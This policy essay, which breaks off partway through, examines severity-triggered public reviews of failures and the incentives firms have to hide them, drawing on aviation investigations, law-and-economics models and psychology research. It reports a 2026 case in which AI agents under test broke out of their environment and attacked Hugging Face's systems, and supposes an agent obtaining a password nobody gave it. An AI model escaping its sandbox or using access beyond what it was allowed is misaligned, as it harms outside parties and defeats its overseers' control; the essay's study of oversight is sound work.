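# Severity-triggered public review of AI failures: what it teaches and what it leads firms to hide

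## What severity-triggered public review is, and the question about it

A severity-triggered public review is an inquiry that must open once a failure causes, or nearly causes, a set amount of harm, and that ends in published findings. Aviation has the best-known example. Hospitals and developers of self-driving cars are subject to rules with some of the same features, and researchers have proposed something similar for companies that build AI. These reviews are meant to help organisations learn from failure, but firms that know what triggers a review may be reluctant to report those events.

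In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *Title 49—Transportation* of the US Code required the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator, to investigate. The NTSB must investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft and put its report online free of charge.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders examined this failure too, but only because OpenAI chose to invite them. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,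 reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI specified the dates in scope and could redact any non-public information, and that its planned repairs lay outside the inquiry. They add that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their text notes it.

### The four parts

The *severity threshold* is the level of actual or potential harm, fixed in advance, at which a duty to report or review begins. Under American transport law, a railway accident usually qualifies if someone dies or property is substantially damaged. For pipelines, significant injury to the environment also counts. A threshold that includes potential harm covers the *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, and lists the level at which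 a risk has to materialise as one of seven design choices. However, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions, including the one in the EU's AI Act, depend on harm that has already happened.

The *trigger* is the rule that determines when a review opens. It is automatic if meeting the threshold is enough, and discretionary if someone decides case by case. The NTSB uses both kinds. It investigates civil aircraft accidents automatically, chooses which highway accidents to investigate, and may also investigate any other transport accident it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. Discretion lets a small staff concentrate on instructive cases, but it also lets the people facing investigation lobby whoever decides.

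A *public review* here means an inquiry by a body other than the firm involved, with published findings. How independent that body is depends on who pays, who can compel evidence and who decides the final text. The NTSB can issue subpoenas. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on the company for every transcript they read.

Reviews also differ in how much they publish, from a short summary to a full report with its supporting evidence, and in how long they take to publish it, which can be years. If the NTSB has not finished a report within two years of an accident, it must explain the delay to Congress and then report its progress every 90 days.

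### What a review is not

People confuse reviews with incident reports, enforcement cases and lawsuits. An incident report is a notice that something went wrong, usually filed by the firm itself before anyone knows why. An aircraft operator, for instance, has ten days after an accident to file one, whereas the inquiry may run for a year or more. In an enforcement case, a regulator asks whether the firm broke a rule and what penalty it deserves. In a lawsuit, a court decides who owes what to whom.

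The purpose of a review is to find out why the failure happened and what would prevent the next one. In its investigation rules, the NTSB (2022) describes its inquiries as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and says their purpose is not to assign liability or blame. In practice, the separation between fact-finding and blame is less clear, because a firm that helps an investigator also has to consider how a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer might use the same facts.

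The fourth is the firm's own post-mortem. A company's engineers know its systems better than outsiders do and can start work the day they notice the problem, but the company chooses which questions to ask. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion the same day the outside investigators published theirs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's account left out the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents. A public review can use a post-mortem without depending on it. For example, a firm that formally takes part in an NTSB investigation must hand over the findings of any internal review it conducts because of the accident.

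### Learning and defensive disclosure

*Learning* here means a change in practice, at the firm or across its industry, that makes a similar failure less likely. Collecting reports is not enough, and Sidhu and colleagues make the same point about AI incident data.

The most direct sign that people have learned from a review is that the same kind of failure stops recurring. Serious failures are rare, though, so this can take many years to establish. It takes less time to see whether fixes were adopted. After the Washington collision, the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board found 11 of the responses unacceptable. For example, the FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position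 of nearby aircraft. Such a count measures whether anyone acted on the findings, but not whether flying became safer, because an agency can adopt a fix that does not work.

*Defensive disclosure* is reporting that a firm shapes to limit legal or reputational loss. The firm may classify an event narrowly, delay notice, redact the narrative, word it vaguely or avoid looking for causes. Most of these practices leave evidence. Suppose firms must report events that cause at least $1 million of damage. If an authority later finds many events estimated at $950,000 and hardly any at $1,050,000, firms have probably been understating the damage. Notices that arrive on the last permitted day and narratives with the causal paragraph blacked out also suggest defensive disclosure.

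None of these signs is proof. Late notice may mean that a firm was hiding something or that it did not yet know. By Forlini's account, OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. The Army's own inquiry into the Washington collision is harder to interpret. According to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026), the Army completed its report in May 2026 but released it only in October, after months of pressure from the families of the dead. The published version had redactions and spread responsibility broadly across the service. The Army may have legitimate secrets to protect, but a bereaved father who had flown Black Hawks for the Army said he needed more details.

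Yet the NTSB was pleased with the Army's progress on seven of the eight recommendations addressed to it, a much better record than the FAA's. So an organisation can be slow and guarded in what it discloses and still change what it does. Learning and defensive disclosure are separate, so a study that measures one has not measured the other.

### Three systems to compare

Transport accident boards such as the NTSB are the fullest version of severity-triggered public review, because they have all four parts, at least for aircraft. They have operated for decades, long enough for researchers to trace what became of their recommendations, which the boards generally cannot enforce. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes an independent agency, modeled on these boards, to investigate significant AI incidents.

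Hospitals use severity to trigger reviews, but the findings mostly stay confidential. A *sentinel event* is a patient safety event that results in death, permanent harm or severe harm and calls for immediate review. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, expects the hospital to carry out the review itself. This is generally a *root cause analysis*, a structured inquiry that traces the event back to the conditions that produced it. Medicine therefore offers some evidence on what people admit when few others will see it. However, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Dixon and Frase's brief, found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

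The system for automated vehicles relies heavily on companies' reports about their own products. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to notify it of certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes data from those reports. The agency decides whether to investigate, and it also has enforcement powers. Of the three systems, this one's technology is closest to AI.

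### Two predictions

Supporters of public review expect it to produce learning. An outside investigator with legal powers can obtain evidence that no firm would volunteer, and can spot patterns across companies that do not talk to each other. Publication lets competitors learn from an accident without having one themselves. It also provides a list of recommendations that anyone can use to check later conduct. An automatic trigger may also make the process less hostile, because if every serious failure leads to an inquiry, opening one is not an accusation.

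Sceptics focus on the incentives the same rule creates inside the firm. Because the threshold is fixed in advance, managers and their lawyers know exactly how severe a failure must be to trigger a review, and the firm often holds the evidence of whether an event meets that threshold. An engineer who writes down a candid account of the cause may be creating evidence for a plaintiff. The easiest response is to classify events narrowly, write little and not search very hard for near misses, since the firm can't report events it hasn't noticed. If the sceptics are right, the public learns a good deal about the few failures that reach a review and less than before about all the others.

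Both predictions could easily be right, each for a different kind of failure, because much depends on who can see the failure. An airline cannot avoid review of a crashed airliner by classifying the crash as something less serious. When the harm is less obvious, even aviation classifications can be disputed. Under *Title 49—Transportation*, an aircraft's owner or operator may appeal when NTSB staff determine that an event was an accident, unless someone died. An AI failure may leave its clearest traces in the developer's own logs. The Hugging Face intrusion had an outside victim, which disclosed it five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility. If the agents had done all their damage within OpenAI's systems, no outsider would have been in a position to raise the alarm. California requires AI developers to report some incidents, but officials there said that even this intrusion did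 not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief.

### Why counting reports does not settle it

The obvious test is to see whether reports go up or down after a review system begins. On its own this tells us almost nothing, because the number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = failures × share the firm detects × share of those it reports

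Suppose a firm has 100 failures in a year, detects 50 of them and reports 30. In the year after a public review, it has 60 failures, detects 50 because its monitoring has improved, and reports 42. Its reports have risen by 40 per cent even though its failures have fallen by 40 per cent. If the firm instead responds to the review by withholding reports, it might have 100 failures again and report only 15. Its safety would appear to have improved because its reports had halved, even though it had as many failures as before.

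AI incidents are harder to count than plane crashes. Detection is patchy. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Public databases of AI incidents depend on press coverage and submissions, and one runs a leaderboard to encourage submitters, so the totals partly reflect what journalists choose to cover and how much volunteers submit. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. A fault that recurs across many deployments of a model could count once or thousands of times, a problem that Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved ones.

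These problems have partial remedies. Dividing by miles driven or tasks completed corrects for growth in use, but not for how candidly firms report. Deaths are harder to hide than minor faults, so a fall in deaths alongside a rise in reports of minor faults is decent evidence of learning. A second record that the firm does not control, such as police files or insurance claims, is better still, because researchers can use it to estimate how much the firm left out.

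Most of the evidence has to come from other sources, and each kind has its own limitation. A mathematical model of incentives can show when hiding a failure is advantageous, given assumptions about penalties and the chance of getting caught, but it can't supply the real values. Experimenters can change a single condition, such as whether participants expect blame, and observe what people then disclose, but participants risk far less than an engineer whose employer faces a lawsuit. Interviews get closer to the fears such an engineer might have, but they rely on people's accounts of their own honesty, and anyone who concealed something has reason to keep concealing it.

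Statistical studies of firms after accidents or bad publicity cover real conduct on a large scale, but it is hard to establish cause from them. An exceptionally bad year tends to be followed by a better one whatever anybody does, which can make any intervention look effective. Researchers can use the archives of accident boards and hospitals to follow a recommendation from the finding to its adoption or refusal, sometimes over decades, but these archives contain nothing about events that nobody reported. Inquiries into automated vehicles and AI agents are closest to the case at issue, though there are few so far. The Hugging Face investigation went ahead on OpenAI's invitation, so it is evidence of what outsiders can find when a company invites them in. Only a compulsory system could show how a company behaves when it has no choice.

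## What models of incentives predict

Four models from law and economics, published between 1994 and 2010, help explain when a firm does better by hiding a failure. They deal with polluters, dishonest employees and makers of risky products, and none specifically models a public review. But a firm that suspects a serious failure must choose whether to investigate and whether to tell anyone, and together the models cover both choices. All four assume that firms and people weigh expected gains against expected losses and choose the option they expect to leave them best off.

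### When owning up pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked what society gains when wrongdoers report themselves. In their basic model, a person decides whether to commit a harmful act and knows exactly what he has done. An authority checks people at random. Each check costs money, always uncovers the truth and leads to a fine for anyone guilty. Someone who confesses pays a smaller fine, and the authority does not check him. He confesses if

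fine for confessing ≤ chance of a check × fine if caught

If the fine for a hidden offence is $10 million and the authority checks one person in ten, confessing has to cost $1 million or less to be worthwhile on average. A $1 million fine for confessing does not weaken deterrence, because an offender expects to lose that amount either way. The authority also saves the cost of checking those who confess, and people who dislike risk get a certain fine instead of an uncertain one.

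Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to produce this result. A public review may offer no discount. For a firm that reports a serious failure, the "fine for confessing" is the whole cost of the review, including lawsuits and lost customers. If a hidden failure has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the firm gains from reporting only if the review would cost less than a tenth of what exposure would.

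### Why a firm might not look

Unlike the offender in that model, a company often has to investigate before it knows whether its employees did wrong. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, showed how liability can discourage it from investigating. They considered strict liability, under which a firm must pay for every wrong its employees commit, however careful it has been. Monitoring staff lowers the firm's expected payments by deterring some wrongs, but raises them by making the remaining wrongs easier for the government to discover.

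In their example, five employees break the rules if nobody monitors them, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each violation, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the rules, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. It therefore does not monitor. Raising the fine makes the problem worse because it increases the extra half a fine the firm expects to pay if it monitors.

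A firm's incentive to investigate is weaker still after a wrong has occurred, because an investigation can no longer deter that wrong but can expose the firm to liability for it. Employees who understand this will not believe a firm that promises to investigate. The argument is most convincing for deliberate misconduct that is already over. After an accident, an inquiry may prevent the next one, which gives the firm its own reason to investigate.

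Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on the firm's diligence. Every firm would pay something for the harm its employees cause, and a firm that failed to monitor, investigate or report would pay much more. Courts would then have to judge whether an investigation was good enough, which is hard when each firm needs its own methods. Arlen and Kraakman also observed that market penalties work like strict liability. This matters for public reviews because much of the loss may come from publicity, and customers who read that a product failed may leave however diligently the firm looked for the cause.

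Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, reached a similar result with a model that has no misbehaving employees. The firm in their model must pay to audit itself to learn how much environmental harm it is causing and how to stop it. The audit also leaves a paper trail that makes the regulator more likely to find out. They cite the Coors Brewing Company, which discovered through a costly review that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed the results, Colorado's health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that the department would not have found on its own.

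A fine can discourage a firm from auditing itself if an audit makes problems easier for the regulator to find. Suppose a leak does $4 million of harm and would cost $3 million to repair. The regulator has a 40 per cent chance of finding it if the firm has done an audit, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The fine is $10 million. A firm that has done the audit expects to pay $4 million if it leaves the leak alone, so it prefers to repair it. A firm that has not done the audit expects to pay only $1 million. An audit would raise that to $3 million, the cost of the repair, so the firm doesn't do one. The leak then goes unrepaired, even though repairing it would cost less than the harm it does.

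In principle, the solution is to fine firms more if they didn't look for problems. If the fine is $40 million for firms that did no audit and $10 million for those that did, both expect to pay $4 million, so skipping the audit no longer saves money. Since a regulator can rarely observe how hard a firm has looked, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested using indirect signs. For example, a regulator who catches a firm with the help of its own incriminating documents can infer that it investigated, and reduce the fine. They also proposed an extra fine for harms that the firm would have repaired if it had known about them. Both ideas conflict with ordinary legal practice, which tends to punish a company more for ignoring a known problem than for never discovering it.

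### What a duty to disclose does to the search for risks

A legislature might respond by requiring firms to disclose whatever they know. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models that rule. In the model, each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how much harm the product causes. Customers cannot tell whether a silent firm has unfavourable results or no results at all. If disclosure is voluntary, firms therefore publish favourable results and withhold the rest.

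Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and is equally likely to produce a good result, which would raise profits by $4 million, or a bad one, which would cut them by $3 million if customers heard about it. A firm that can keep a bad result to itself expects to gain $2 million before the cost of the test, so it runs the test. If the firm must publish either result, its expected gain falls to $500,000, which is less than the test costs, so it doesn't run the test and there is no result to disclose, good or bad.

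Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, with no simple test for telling which. Mandatory disclosure ensures that customers hear whatever bad news firms have. If firms must fully compensate customers for any harm, the two rules have the same effect in the basic model, because customers no longer need the information. That exception is of little help with a public review, which may harm the firm through the reactions of regulators, investors and the press as well as customers.

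### A worked example

A single inequality captures much of this. Suppose a company finds that one of its AI agents has entered a system it had no permission to use, and cannot yet tell whether the harm was large enough to trigger a public review. An inquiry would cost *c* and lead to a fix worth *b* to the company. There is a chance *q* that it would also show the event to be over the severity threshold, in which case the company would lose *L* from the public review. If the company buries the event instead, there is a chance *d* that it surfaces anyway and brings a penalty *F*. The company investigates if

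b + dF > c + qL

Suppose the fix is worth $2 million, the inquiry costs $0.3 million, there is a 20 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and a review would lead to a $10 million loss.

| Situation | For looking (b + dF) | Against looking (c + qL) | Does the firm look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buried event never surfaces (d = 0) | $2m | $2.3m | No |
| The same, with L cut to $4m | $2m | $1.1m | Yes |
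| L still $10m, but d = 0.1 and F = $10m | $3m | $2.3m | Yes |

In the first row, the company turns down a fix worth nearly seven times the cost of finding it. The other two rows show the two tools policymakers have. They can use protection to reduce what an honest firm loses, or detection to increase the risk to a secretive firm.

Both work easily here because the company was close to indifferent about whether to look. If the chance of crossing the threshold were 50 per cent instead of 20, looking would leave the company an expected $5.3 million worse off than not looking. To make looking worthwhile, protection would have to bring the loss from review below $3.4 million, or the chance of exposure would have to exceed 33 per cent. So companies have the most reason not to look into the events most likely to be serious, unless serious events are much harder to hide.

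The inequality also assumes that a company that investigates will report what it finds. Suppose both levers are in use, with *L* at $4 million, *d* at 0.1 and *F* at $10 million, and the company learns that the event was over the threshold. Reporting it now costs $4 million, while concealing it costs an expected $1 million. By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, the company will report only if the chance of exposure rises to at least 40 per cent or the penalty for concealment to at least $40 million, with the other unchanged. It can therefore be much easier to get a firm to investigate than to get it to report.

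If the company can hide its findings without any risk, it can leave the review out of its calculation. It compares $2 million with $0.3 million, investigates, fixes the fault and says nothing. An unenforced reporting duty may therefore lead the firm to make more repairs than a strictly enforced one would, although other firms learn nothing from them.

### The limits of each lever

One form of protection is statement protection, a legal rule that keeps what people tell investigators out of court or enforcement but leaves the underlying facts usable. It lowers *L* only partly, because plaintiffs can still use the facts and customers can still read the report. Arlen and Kraakman doubted that even a broader protection would reassure firms, because officials who had learned of a wrong from the firm would have to ignore what they knew and build their case from other sources. Keeping the findings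 secret would protect the firm better, but the review would no longer be public.

Too much protection also reduces what a firm loses from a failure. By 2000, 21 US states had passed laws that kept environmental self-audits out of evidence to some extent, and some also shielded firms from penalties for violations they found and corrected. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Where the laws protected audit documents or gave limited immunity, pollution tended to fall. More sweeping immunity raised toxic pollution, which they attribute to firms' weaker incentive to prevent it. This pattern matches the theory, though states choose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain part of it.

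Better detection does not weaken a firm's incentive to prevent failures. A regulator can raise *d* by auditing at random, protecting whistleblowers or collecting records from people outside the firm. The penalty for concealment is limited, though, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A $40 million fine deters a start-up with $5 million in the bank little more than a $5 million fine does. And for failures that, unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, have no outside victim, *d* may stay close to zero whatever the regulator does.

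### Just below the line

A severity threshold also gives the firm a reason to understate damage, because its loss jumps at the threshold. In the example, an event assessed just below the threshold brings no public review, while one assessed just above it costs the firm $10 million. The firm would pay almost that much for a lower assessment, and it may not have to lie to get one. If the threshold is $1 million of damage and honest estimates run from $0.8 million to $1.3 million, a manager can choose the lower figure, count only direct losses, or end the inquiry as soon as an estimate falls below the threshold.

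Kaplow and Shavell also worked out the best scheme for harms of several sizes. The authority checks people who report no harm most often, checks less often as the reported harm increases, and does not check those who admit to the worst acts. A review body that looks only at events above a severity threshold does roughly the opposite. The model does support having some threshold, because handling reports of trivial harm can cost more than it saves. But if nobody checks the events below the threshold, firms have a strong incentive to classify borderline cases as below it.

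Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that firms might disclose their milder harms to gain a reprieve from scrutiny and keep the worst ones hidden. They thought a firm that had never investigated might even invent a moderate problem as a distraction. A US Environmental Protection Agency policy could encourage selective disclosure. Since 1995 the agency has waived part of the fine for firms that find a violation through regular audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, but not if the violation caused or might cause serious harm. A firm therefore gets no reduction for admitting a serious violation, and it has a reason to describe a violation of uncertain severity as minor.

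*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a later study by the same two economists, found that the violations disclosed under this policy were minor compared with those the agency's own inspections uncovered. Firms may have been holding back the serious ones, but the contrast alone does not prove it, because the policy offered nothing for disclosing the most serious violations and inspectors may concentrate on places where they expect to find bad ones.

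### The case for compulsion

The models so far mostly support treating firms gently. The opposing argument starts with the benefit to others when one company discovers why its system failed. Companies that use similar systems can avoid the same failure, but the company that paid for the inquiry receives none of that benefit. It may even lose by sharing what it learned, because its rivals get the lesson for free.

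Suppose the fix is worth only $0.2 million to the firm that had the failure, and the inquiry still costs $0.3 million. Five other firms have the same fault and would each gain $0.2 million from the findings. The inquiry is worth $1.2 million to all six firms, but the first firm will not pay for it, even if full protection means a public review would cost it nothing. If inquiries are voluntary, the industry will carry out too few and publish too little of what they find.

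Polinsky and Shavell exclude this effect by assuming that each firm sells a different product. They still find that a firm usually gains less from information about risk than society does, because customers keep part of the benefit. If the demand curve is a straight line and disclosure is compulsory, the firm's share is exactly half. They also construct a case in which the firm gains more than society, so firms are likely, but not certain, to search too little. Adding rivals who could use the same information would normally widen the gap between the firm's gain and society's.

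Their model also suggests that compulsion would have to cover investigation as well as disclosure. A duty to disclose discourages firms from searching only because they remain free not to search. If the government could perfectly control how much they investigated, the duty would have no such drawback. An outside body that opens its own inquiry after a visible disaster partly solves the problem, because its inquiry does not depend on the firm choosing to investigate.

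Failures that only the firm can see are harder to deal with, because a regulator has to know what to ask for. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. An AI developer could likewise run every test on a regulator's list and never examine a kind of failure that nobody had thought to include. The spillover argument therefore most strongly supports compulsory review of failures that outsiders can detect. A duty to report other failures may achieve little until detection improves.

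### What the models leave out

Firms are made up of people with different incentives, so they do not decide as a single actor would. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers bear much of the burden of policing a company without directly bearing its liability. A manager whose bonus depends on a product launch may block an inquiry that would benefit shareholders, and an engineer may insist on one that the company's lawyers would rather avoid. Interviews can establish how lawyers actually advise companies after a breach, which a model cannot do.

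Staff also judge their employer by how it handles failures. Engineers who see a serious fault hidden may resign, stop raising problems or go to a journalist. Going to a journalist raises *d*, while resignations and silence harm the firm in ways the inequality leaves out. A pilot or doctor may also report mistakes out of professional duty, and may stop if managers make reporting a matter of weighing gains and losses.

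The loss from review, *L*, also varies, and its size is an empirical question. Each review may look like a scandal if reviews are rare, but if every company in an industry goes through them regularly, customers may come to see them as routine, and *L* will fall without any change in the law.

Finally, people can be honestly wrong about severity. The inequality assumes the company knows *q*, but the first engineer to see an odd log entry may think it is trivial. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Neither a lighter penalty for reporting nor a heavier one for concealment will change the behaviour of someone who sees nothing to report. Punishing that person as if they had chosen not to look encourages staff to report every small fault, and the review body then has to find the serious failures among them.

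## Experiments and interviews on how people respond to scrutiny

The incentive models treat the cost of a review as a fixed sum, but part of it depends on how fairly investigators judge people who had to act without knowing what would happen. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, mostly in students, and have also studied how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves. Because students in these experiments have little to hide, interviews with people who respond to cyberattacks show more of what professionals do when a failure could end in court.

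### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on it. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four ways it might have ended. Some students read only this. Others also read a sentence saying which ending was the true one, though it was usually false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

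Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. This was the largest gap Fischhoff found, but in all 24 of his comparisons the reported ending seemed more likely to students who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won also thought this fact mattered much more than did those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

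In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending. The gap was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. So telling investigators to ignore the outcome would probably not help much.

When a review opens only after a bad outcome, every investigator already knows what happened. Fischhoff calculated that knowing an outcome roughly doubled its apparent odds, and more than doubled them for unlikely outcomes. If engineers had honestly estimated the risk of a failure at 5 per cent, doubling the odds would make it look like more than 9 per cent. An investigator might then call the decision to go ahead careless, and engineers who expect that verdict have a reason to say little.

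Hindsight also makes it harder to learn from a failure. If the failure looks easy to foresee, it is natural to conclude that somebody ignored the signs. The firm may replace that person and keep the forecasting method that missed the danger. Fischhoff made a similar point about history, arguing that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them see little reason to change the rules they use to predict the future.

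FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's results and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, when they repeated the second experiment with 890 people. But Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original was hard to replicate. Many of Fischhoff's groups had only about 20 members, so his estimates of the effect's size are less certain than the general idea.

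### Good decisions that turn out badly

People can judge a risk correctly and still be unfair to the person who took it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 American undergraduates to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. The students were given all the relevant information the doctor had. On average, they rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

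Across all matched cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.7 points higher. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the ratings of those seven also showed the bias.

Medicine is complicated, and the students may have suspected the doctor of missing something, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple bets, in which nobody could have known more. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings.

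Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. This gives a firm some reason to be candid, because an investigator who can read the engineers' risk estimates from before the failure has less need to infer carelessness from the damage. But the students in their experiments had full information and were still biased by outcomes, so a candid firm cannot count on fair treatment.

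Baron and Hershey also remark that governments rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. A severity threshold makes this habit a rule, which can mislead even an unbiased investigator. Suppose AI companies release 1,000 products in a year and skip a certain safety test for 600 of them. Twenty products fail badly, and 12 of those had skipped the test. A review of the failures might well blame the missing test. But the companies also skipped it for 588 of the 980 products that caused no trouble, so the rate is 60 per cent in both groups. Investigators can discover this only by looking at the successes, and a trigger based on harm doesn't prompt them to do that.

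### Near misses

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because managers count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards, regardless of the statistical risk. In one experiment, they showed all participants data on past failures but gave only some of them a paragraph about near misses.

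In a later paper with Matthew Cronin, they reported that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and take more risk. The security writer Schneier (2015) reproduced the paper's abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, describes the research as unequivocal that near misses reassure people far more often than they alarm them. The article adds that safety professionals are almost alone in treating near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

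An engineer who dismisses an odd log entry is therefore a fairly ordinary case. Suppose an AI agent obtains a password for an outside system during a test, but the test ends before the agent uses it. The team may conclude that its safeguards worked. If the law requires it to report "serious near misses", it will then report nothing, and it will not be lying. Reporting depends less on whether anyone felt alarmed if the rule names something observable, such as an agent obtaining a password that nobody gave it. The firm still has to look at its logs, and by AIHA's account it would do better to have a safety specialist read them than the team that ran the test.

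### Expecting to answer for a decision

The evidence so far has been about people who judge others, but *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) studied people who expect to be judged. The 325 participants gave their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were confidential, while the rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Of those expecting a conversation, some knew the other person was liberal, some knew the person was conservative, and some had no information about the person's views.

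Participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on the issues. Half wrote before marking their opinions on a scale, and half wrote afterwards, when they had already taken a position. Coders scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7, though nobody reached 7. An answer that considered only one side got 1, and one that recognised two sides without connecting them got 3.

| Whom participants expected to face | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
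|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants' thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. Once they had taken a position, expecting to defend it made their thinking more one-sided than expecting no audience did. Taking a position in private did not have this effect. The differences are modest, since even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2, but their direction depends on whether people write before or after taking a position.

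An inquiry after an accident comes at a worse time than one before release, because the managers who approved the release have already taken a position and must now defend it. Tetlock and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. If people in a company under investigation behave this way, their explanations may be one-sided even when they mean to be honest.

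A standing rule that any serious failure will lead to an outside inquiry can also give engineers who know of it a reason to think through objections before a release, while they can still act on them. The incentive models leave out this argument for an automatic trigger. But the participants expected a conversation within an hour or so, whereas an engineer may regard an inquiry as a remote possibility. The benefit probably shrinks as serious failures become rarer.

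It may also shrink as the investigators become predictable. In the experiment, participants who knew their audience's politics moved towards the audience's views, but only if they had written down their thoughts before taking a position. Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal audience averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale of liberalism, compared with 4.8 for those expecting no audience. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and snap back when the audience has gone. A firm that knows which documents a review body always asks for could prepare those documents and change little else.

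Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. The effect depends, among other things, on when people are asked to account for themselves, what they know about the audience, and whether they are judged by results (outcome accountability) or by how they reached the decision (process accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) compare these two kinds of accountability in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*.

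A severity trigger selects cases by outcome, but investigators can still judge how the team made its decisions. They could ask whether it looked for evidence against its plan and whether its reasoning was sound given what it knew. A careful but unlucky team would then have something to gain from opening its files. However, firms might produce paperwork that only looks careful, and reviewers who ignored results entirely could not tell whether the process they praised made anyone safer.

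Professionals also write for particular readers. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, found that managers who had to justify their answers did not always emphasise the most accurate information. It describes how staff in research and client service tend to favour numbers, as their supervisors do, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. Having to justify their answers could push each group further towards its own habits. Just after a serious failure, everyone in a company may write with a plaintiff's lawyer in mind.

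### What lawyers do after a cyberattack

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examined that situation through 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022. The interviewees included 23 lawyers, as well as forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. The forensic investigators work for outside security firms that companies hire to find out how attackers got in.

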